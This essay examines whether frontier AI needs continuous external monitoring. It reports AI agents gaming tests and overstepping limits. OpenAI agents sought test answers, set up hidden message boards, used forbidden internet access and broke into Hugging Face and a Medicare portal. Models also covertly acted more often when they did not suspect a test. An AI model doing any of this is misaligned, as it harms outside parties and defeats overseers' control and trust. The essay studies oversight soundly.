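# Is Continuous External Monitoring of Fast-Advancing AI Systems Needed?

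## What is continuous external monitoring of AI?

Continuous external monitoring of AI means that people outside an AI company steadily watch the company and its most capable systems, rather than checking them at a few fixed moments such as a product launch. By the end of 2026 it existed only in parts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. People disagree about whether AI needs this kind of monitoring and whether those arrangements qualify, partly because they use the same word for different things.

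The systems at issue are frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The newest model behind ChatGPT is an example. The exact cutoff is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests. By that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because others have overtaken it.

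An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to arrange a train trip to Edinburgh opens the websites, compares the fares and fills in the booking form, whereas a chatbot asked about the trains replies with text.

Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. With a series of checkpoints, an evaluator can trace when a capability or unwanted behavior first appeared, which the finished model alone does not show.

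Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the public can use it. For example, a programmer at the company might ask an unreleased model to fix a software bug. A safety check tied to the public launch would come too late to cover that use.

### Testing, auditing, supervising, monitoring

The debate runs together four activities, which differ in what the outsider examines and in what the outsider can do about the result.

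Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported such a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Apollo checked whether the model would act covertly or deceive strategically without being told to, and how capable it was of sabotaging AI research. Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors. However, it also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, and this evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) made Apollo less confident in the good result. Even without that problem, a test describes one model under the tester's conditions and gives little information about what the company does with the model at other times.

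An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine not only a company's models, including models it never releases, but also its security and how it makes safety decisions. Something close to this already happens with risk reports, in which AI companies argue how large the risks from their models are. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that the public version lacks. It also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR calls the result a review, which is probably more accurate than "audit" because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to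 audit against.

They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception about anything significant. Nobody is yet technically able to audit at either of the top two levels, so readers learn rather little from hearing that outsiders have "audited" an AI company unless they know the level.

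The industry prefers a looser term, "third-party assessment." The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the company's own evaluations, testing its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the company lacks. The paper does not cover audits or checks of legal compliance, and the Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work without replacing it. Supplying expertise or staff is not necessarily oversight, because a biologist hired to fill a gap in the company's staff is a third party but may be doing the company's work rather than checking it.

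*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), defines supervision as information gathering combined with discretionary authority, the freedom to judge case by case what to demand. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, evaluate a new product before it reaches the market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. METR has no comparable power to require changes. It can publish an alarming conclusion about Anthropic, but it cannot order the company to stop a training run.

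Monitoring a running system means collecting data about it while people or other programs use it, in order to detect changes soon after they happen. Changes are frequent and often unannounced. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators face practical obstacles such as companies switching to a weaker version of a model, without telling anyone, when their servers are overloaded. An early project called stampr-AI looks for such changes from outside by checking whether the "fingerprint" of a model's answers has shifted. Such a tool can show that a model has changed since its last audit, but someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

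### What makes monitoring continuous

Monitoring can be more or less continuous. Michael Bennett, an AI governance researcher and GovAI fellow who trained as a political philosopher, divides continuousness into four dimensions. He models them largely on financial regulation, as part of his argument that AI companies should be supervised in a similar way.

Monitoring arrangements differ most obviously in how often information flows. At one end, a company hands over information only when something happens, such as the launch of a new product. More continuous arrangements use annual, quarterly, weekly or daily reports. A large bank files several of these, each covering different matters. An AI company might report weekly on which unreleased models its staff are using and annually on how it makes safety decisions.

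Monitoring can also vary in how automated it is. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American securities trading, collects reports of all transactions and uses algorithms to search them for signs of manipulation, because there are too many for human staff to read. An AI company could similarly pass on data from its internal monitoring systems, or figures on its compute, the computing power it uses to train and run models. Bennett warns against treating a live data feed as the most intense form of monitoring, because algorithms need data in a standard format, which leaves out whatever nobody expected to need.

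Continuous external monitoring emphasizes inquiries that the monitor starts, such as spot checks, unscheduled questions and open-ended analyses. These are harder for a company to prepare for than an inspection whose questions and timing it knows in advance.

The last item on the list is regular contact with staff. Bank supervisors meet people at every level of a bank, from the board to individual specialists, and can ask how someone became comfortable with a particular decision, which reporting forms don't cover.

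Bennett describes continuous oversight as constant light monitoring combined with periodic deep examinations of particular topics. This does not require a person to read every log. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar structure for auditing, in which the frequency of each check depends on how quickly its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an examination once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or a serious incident triggers its own review. They want automated, uninterrupted monitoring of model behaviour and software settings, which can change at any time, because an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For the same reason, they would have each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

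Brundage's group applies the term "continuous monitoring" mainly to the automated layer. A company could keep a promise of continuous monitoring in that narrower sense with a data feed and no conversation with an outsider. On Bennett's view, this would leave out much of what supervisors learn.

Working inside a company is also different from monitoring it continuously. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works within the company over a long period, with access close to that of an employee. But some arrangements called "embedded" are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one. These are deep examinations with an end date. British bank regulators, by contrast, supervise banks continuously but generally do not station staff there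 permanently.

### What makes it external

A monitor can be independent of an AI company in one respect and dependent on it in another. How external it is depends on who pays for the monitoring, who grants access, and who decides what the public can read.

METR is fairly independent of Anthropic financially. Anthropic does not pay for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's funds come from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Commercial auditors usually depend on fees from the firms they check. Brundage and colleagues think that banning fees tied to the result is not enough, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

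METR's weakest point is access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. But Anthropic grants this access voluntarily. The writer SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over the company that Anthropic could not take back at will. A state supervisor tends to depend on the companies it oversees for money rather than access. Banks commonly pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot refuse the supervisor access, because the law grants it. Depending on a company for access seems more serious than depending on it for money, at least where the law also sets the fee.

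How much of an evaluator's report the public sees usually depends on redaction, the removal of material before publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions by arguing that the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Having an outsider's word instead of the company's is an improvement for readers, but they still cannot check the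 reasoning themselves.

### Two claims in one

The thesis that fast-advancing AI systems need continuous external monitoring combines the claim that oversight must be continuous with the claim that it must be external, and either can be true without the other.

If a company's own safety team monitored its agents around the clock, reported honestly what it saw, and kept records good enough that nobody had reason to doubt them, oversight might need to be continuous but not external. If models did no harm before release and did not change afterward, an outside test of each new model would be enough, and continuous monitoring would add little except cost.

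The two claims also rest on different grounds, so evidence for one does not establish the other. The case for continuous monitoring is that systems change fast and safety can deteriorate quickly between checks. The case for external monitoring is that AI companies have a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe also wants to release it on schedule. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

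In practice, a strong case for external oversight also makes continuity more valuable. An inspector who visits twice a year depends on the company's account of the months in between, and those gaps matter more when there is less reason to trust that account.

### From outside tests to embedded evaluators

- March 2023: GPT-4 launches after OpenAI has let outside evaluators test early checkpoints.
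- August 2025: The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies use outside assessors.
- October 2025: METR publishes a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues describe existing outside assessments as "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life".
- February to March 2026: For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators assess the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
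- March 2026: METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledges ongoing, employee-like access for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman follows on 12 September.
- September 2026: Anthropic signs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.
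- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun to receive that access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which fall short of Altman's pledge in the view of Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

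## Why might testing before release not be enough?

For many products, a test before release is enough. An agency can crash a few cars of a new design and buyers can rely on the result for years, because the cars that leave the factory later are the same as the ones it wrecked. People who want continuous monitoring think AI models are unlike cars in ways that matter here. Their argument has four premises:

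1. Companies use models in their own work before releasing them.
2. Models, and what people can do with them, change after release.
3. Capability grows a lot between one review and the next.
4. Models may behave differently when someone is testing them.

If any one of these claims is true, a test before release can miss something important. But none of them fully establishes that monitoring must be continuous. A company could test earlier to cover internal use, and test again after each update. If models can tell when they are being tested, evaluators could try to build more realistic tests. The case for continuous monitoring also depends on the claim that waiting for the next test is harmful, or that some faults only appear in ordinary use.

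### Use before release

Companies use AI models before releasing them. METR's early 2026 risk report covered agents already in use inside four AI companies, and OpenAI has disclosed cases of its own agents misbehaving. An unreleased model has fewer users than a public one, but it may have access to things customers can't access, such as the code for training its successor or the software that monitors other agents.

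Testing before internal deployment instead of before launch may not be enough, because internal deployment may not have a clear starting date. An engineer might try a checkpoint one afternoon, and a whole team might adopt a later one the following week, while training continues.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot and proposes testing at intervals across a model's whole life, whenever the risk is likely to have risen enough to matter. One such moment is when a model still in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. Noticing this requires running the benchmarks regularly during training, so even testing triggered by events needs a modest amount of steady measurement.

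Apollo Research would go further and have outsiders assess training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. But it thinks that understanding how models come to scheme (secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend) takes different skills from building them, and that an evaluator serving several developers can bring those skills together. This only works if such assessments become normal across the industry, which has not happened.

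### Changes after release

A company can change a model's abilities without training a new model. AISI lists several ways: connecting the model to web search or other software, fine-tuning it (giving it extra training) for a specialist field, letting it take in longer documents, or letting customers fine-tune it. Suppose evaluators test a model as a chatbot in March and conclude that it can't do much harm because it can only produce text. If the company gives it a web browser and a payment account in June, the March conclusion no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

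The company knows when it makes these changes, so it could schedule a new test for each. Changes made by other people are harder to handle. AISI's examples are new software for turning models into agents and new methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Publishing such a method immediately makes every affected model more dangerous, but no launch prompts developers to review them. An evaluator would need to be monitoring for such changes already to know that a new test was due.

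AI companies seem to accept, in some form, that testing before release is not enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring after launch, along with training and safeguards, among the measures that keep the model safe. Because the company does this monitoring itself, the example supports the case for continuous oversight but not for external oversight.

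### How much changes between reviews

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't mean that a model can run unattended for that long, or that it can do any two-hour office task.

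Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or roughly seven months. METR's latest figure is about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates 4.8 months for June 2023 to February 2026, using a separate set of machine-learning tasks and a language model's estimates of how long those tasks take humans.

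If the horizon doubles every d months, then over the T months between two reviews it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to how outdated a review becomes:

| Doubling time | Growth over 2 months | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4.8 months (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
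| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

At the latest rate of progress, an auditor who visited once a year would find models completing tasks ten times as long as the year before.

New models also arrive often. Between April 2025 and February 2026, six models took the lead on the WeirdML tasks, one to three months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. With models improving this fast, the guess already felt much too conservative by early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Individual companies can be slower. Before Gemini 4 Argon, Google had gone seven months without a new proprietary model outside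 its Flash line, as the Chinese technology site 新智元 noted in *刚刚，谷歌Gemini 4 Argon杀回前三！追平GPT-6 Astra，Token价只要1/5* (2026).

If outsiders test every new model before launch and launches come every two months, testing speeds up along with the technology, without a separate rule to make it continuous. Rapid growth is therefore a stronger objection to annual or twice-yearly audits than to tests tied to releases.

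Good pre-release tests take time. AISI sorts its tests into tiers, and a worrying result in one tier leads to the next. The quick automated tests take one to two weeks, the standard tests another one to two weeks, and the most thorough, which can include experiments with human volunteers, several weeks more. Testing a model that triggered every tier could easily take more than a month, by which time a competitor may have released something better. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon. In the spring of 2026, it had not yet published figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, lists METR and Apollo Research among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

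#### Is progress really that fast?

There are good reasons not to take the time horizons literally. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Before its November update, it called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal doublings need not mean equal gains in ability.

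But the doubling time matters more than the horizon for deciding how often to review a model, and its estimate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

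A more serious worry is that the test tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's newer tests support this concern. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a review schedule based on those tasks would probably exaggerate how quickly a model's judgment changes. However, a computer can also check the results of some dangerous skills, such as breaking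 into computers.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon offers the best evidence that progress is not accelerating. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. The evidence has since become less clear. METR concluded in November that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Later that month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits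 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The argument for continuous monitoring doesn't depend on acceleration, however. Steady progress also makes an old review misleading if it is fast. But if progress is steady, regulators can choose a review interval now and expect it to remain suitable, whereas under acceleration any fixed interval eventually becomes too long.

### Models that notice the test

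More frequent tests are of limited use if the model behaves well only during tests. Researchers can most easily look for evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader wants. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn reported awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

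A model's remarks about being tested matter only if the belief changes what it does. Apollo and OpenAI tested this directly by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits had opposite effects, it is hard to explain the result as a side effect of altering the text. An evaluator who ran only the unedited test would have reported 13.2%, little more than half the rate o3 showed with those passages removed.

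o3 is an old model by now, and newer ones may keep such thoughts out of their written reasoning. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview, using tools that read the model's internal activity as well as its text. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while the internal signs appeared 6.5% of the time. If those tools are roughly right, someone who only read the reasoning would have missed most of the cases.

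Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity, and versions of the model in which the company has suppressed the sense of being tested. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from that access, but its reasoning seems sound because nobody can run the o3 experiment through the chat window that customers use. But this is mainly an argument for better tests. It supports continuous monitoring only if ordinary use contains evidence that even a well-equipped tester cannot reproduce.

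#### The Transluce experiment

An experiment that Transluce published in August 2026 suggests that models respond differently depending on who is asking. Coding assistants often receive the user's email address automatically. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this to give Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, each with an email address and a short note on the person's background. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

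The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own behavior in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. The researchers ran 100 items for each setup and compared each identity's average with the ordinary Americans' average.

On average the differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems, and it graded more harshly by 0.11 points out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often as before. But some individual effects were large. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request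 as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing AI, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities and had the five largest overall effects.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, significantly in 16. In older models, the reason was often visible in the reasoning traces. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in less than 3%, though their behavior still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

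None of this is evidence that a model is hiding something dangerous. Most of the measures are statements about confidence or grades, and the researchers say the effects were not obviously harmful in the situations they tried. The effects are still awkward for outside evaluators, because a safety researcher with a recognizable name is the sort of person who might run the test. The invented employees produced weaker effects in the same direction, so sending someone unknown would help only partly. A false name would help more, although models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

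#### Can watching ordinary use replace testing?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that test environments can't be trusted on their own and that auditors must sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the experiment, is not convinced by human review of random interactions because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." Both spoke to Krywko for the September 2026 Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

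Steinhardt is right that a sample of conversations can only contain what has already happened. It may well miss rare faults that have already occurred, too. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. A tester can set up the rare situation on purpose and run it a thousand times, and can also try out uses expected next year before any customer does.

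But Chiodo's point still holds. A test that the model recognizes gives a poor estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use, and sampling real use is the natural way to correct that estimate. A modest sample is enough for common faults. Testing and sampling have different weaknesses, so it is sensible to add sampling to testing, particularly for behavior that models are likely to suppress when they suspect a test. Sampling also provides the most direct case for continuous monitoring, because ordinary use goes on all the time.

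### The cost of waiting

How much does it help to look more often? Suppose that a fault arises at a random moment between two reviews, which are T weeks apart. On average, the next review is half an interval away, or T/2. If each review catches the fault with probability p, catching it takes 1/p reviews on average, which adds 1/p − 1 full intervals after the first one. The expected delay is therefore:

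T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A thorough review every 26 weeks that catches a fault half the time would take an average of 26 × (2 − 0.5), or 39 weeks, to find it. At METR's latest doubling time, models would by then be completing tasks more than five times as long. A crude weekly check that catches the fault only one time in ten would find it sooner, after an average of 1 × (10 − 0.5), or 9.5 weeks. Even a 26-week review that never missed anything would take 13 weeks on average. The weekly check's chance of catching the fault would have to fall to about 2.5% before it took 39 weeks.

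This result strongly supports frequent checks, but only for faults whose harm builds up over time, such as a model that gives slightly dangerous advice to many people. If an agent can do irreversible damage within an hour, a delay of 9.5 weeks is hardly better than one of 39, and the company needs something that blocks the action before it happens.

The formula also assumes that the checks miss independently, so that a fault missed this week has the same one-in-ten chance of being caught next week. That is often false. A weekly check might always catch the same tenth of faults and never the rest, perhaps because it only scans the model's written reasoning and most faults leave no trace there. In the first week, it would find 10% of faults, just as a check with independent misses would. After a year, the check with independent misses would have found 99.6% of faults, while this one would still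 have found only 10%.

Evaluation awareness could produce a blind spot of this kind, since a model that recognizes a check once will probably recognize it when it is repeated. Repeating a check therefore helps much less than the formula implies unless the methods vary. Weekly log scans and occasional deep examinations, in which people interview staff and study the model's internal activity, are less likely to share a blind spot than a year of identical scans. Bennett and Brundage's group both recommend roughly this combination.

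## Could AI companies monitor their own systems?

AI companies could do both the weekly scans and the deep examinations themselves. They already have the logs, the engineers who understand them and the power to switch a model off, so outsiders have to contribute enough to make up for knowing less. People who think they do usually point to companies' incentives and to how little everyone else can find out.

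### Incentives and information

A company that delays a release bears the cost of the delay, in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. If it releases too early and the model causes an accident, other people bear part of the harm. Suppose that waiting a month costs D and removes a chance p of an accident that would do harm H. The company would bear a share s of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting pays for the company only if

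p × s × H > D

but it pays for everyone taken together if p × H > D. When D falls between the two, a company that follows its own interest goes ahead although the expected harm is larger than the cost of waiting. To take invented numbers, let a month's delay cost $20 million and remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, of which the company would bear a tenth. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's share is only $10 million, so it doesn't wait.

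Even an honest company may do too little to look for faults in its systems and disclose them, because it bears the burden of both while much of the benefit goes to others.

The calculation leaves out that a delay also hurts customers who would have used the model, and that a company that depends on its reputation may bear a large share of the harm from a well-publicized accident. Monitoring by itself doesn't change the company's incentives. An outside monitor has to be able either to make the company bear more of the harm, for example by publishing its findings, or to pass them to someone who can order the company to wait.

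Outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents had none, missed them, or kept quiet. This also hurts careful companies, because they can't show that they are more careful than their competitors. An outsider who reads the company's incident records can find out whether it kept quiet. Finding out what the company missed takes much more work, because the outsider has to search the raw logs for problems that the company's staff weren't looking for.

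### The case for leaving it to the company

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. It regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work, and says developers bring in outsiders when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in expertise, but it does little about incentives, because the company that would benefit from a lenient check also decides when the check happens and how deep it goes.

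Company staff can also act immediately. When OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into another company, its staff blocked the test the agents had been taking and cut off the agents' network access the same day. Five days later, the staff stopped all training and use of the main model involved. An outside evaluator could only have asked the company to take these steps. Keeping monitoring inside the company also limits how many people have access to unreleased models, which makes theft less likely.

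A company can try to build some independence into its own organization. An internal audit department checks the work of other departments but reports to the board of directors, so the managers whose work it checks are not its bosses. Publicly listed companies and banks usually have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such a department could do at an AI company. It could audit at three levels:

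- **Models:** whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves.
- **Systems:** whether access controls, logging and alarms work in practice.
- **Governance:** who can stop a release, and whether warnings reach them.

Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. A fully in-house team is less likely to leak secrets but also less independent. Like Brundage's group, they want some subjects audited more often than others, partly because frequent audits slow down the developers and safety teams who must answer the auditors' questions.

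Internal audit works well when a warning reaches someone in the company and goes no further, because the auditor can take it to the board. It works less well against the incentive problem, because directors are responsible for the company's interests. If an auditor told them that an agent had broken into a hospital's computers, they might still not tell the hospital.

### What companies commit to in writing

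Few AI companies had committed to internal audit by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations from the framework and their reasons.

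Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk.

A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The typical company falls furthest behind its competitors' existing commitments in governance, which is also the area where AI companies can borrow most from other industries.

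The percentages depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Scoring involved judgment, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the first author of the work that supplied the criteria. They checked whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging how good it was, and a company's practice may differ from what it has written down. For example, a company could have a good audit department that its framework doesn't mention. California can also fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks a safeguard, though it is better evidence that outsiders can't count on the safeguard being there.

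### The break-in at Hugging Face

Companies' actions in 2026 are more informative than their earlier promises. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the episode back to the spring. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and replied in the same way, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.

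A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity test, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Staff took it offline and restricted the agents' access, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built another board and were back on the internet.

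Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), blaming an autonomous AI agent. It didn't know whose agent it was, and the model behind it was still unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

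The agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own network. An alert about activity there led investigators to the agents on 19 July. The next day, the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen passwords, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. These dates are consistent with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice if the agents had attacked only other companies, since the alert that exposed them was about activity on its own network.

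Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and others that it saw but did not act on. In the case of the 27 June alarm, staff saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue. OpenAI also had an automated review system that could have helped. The system checks what agents do in OpenAI's commercial products, but it was switched off for these tests. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

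### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's other cases

On 19 June, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from a different Australian agency. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

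The delays are unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

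Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) reported his complaint about the wait. OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Albanese then called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public.

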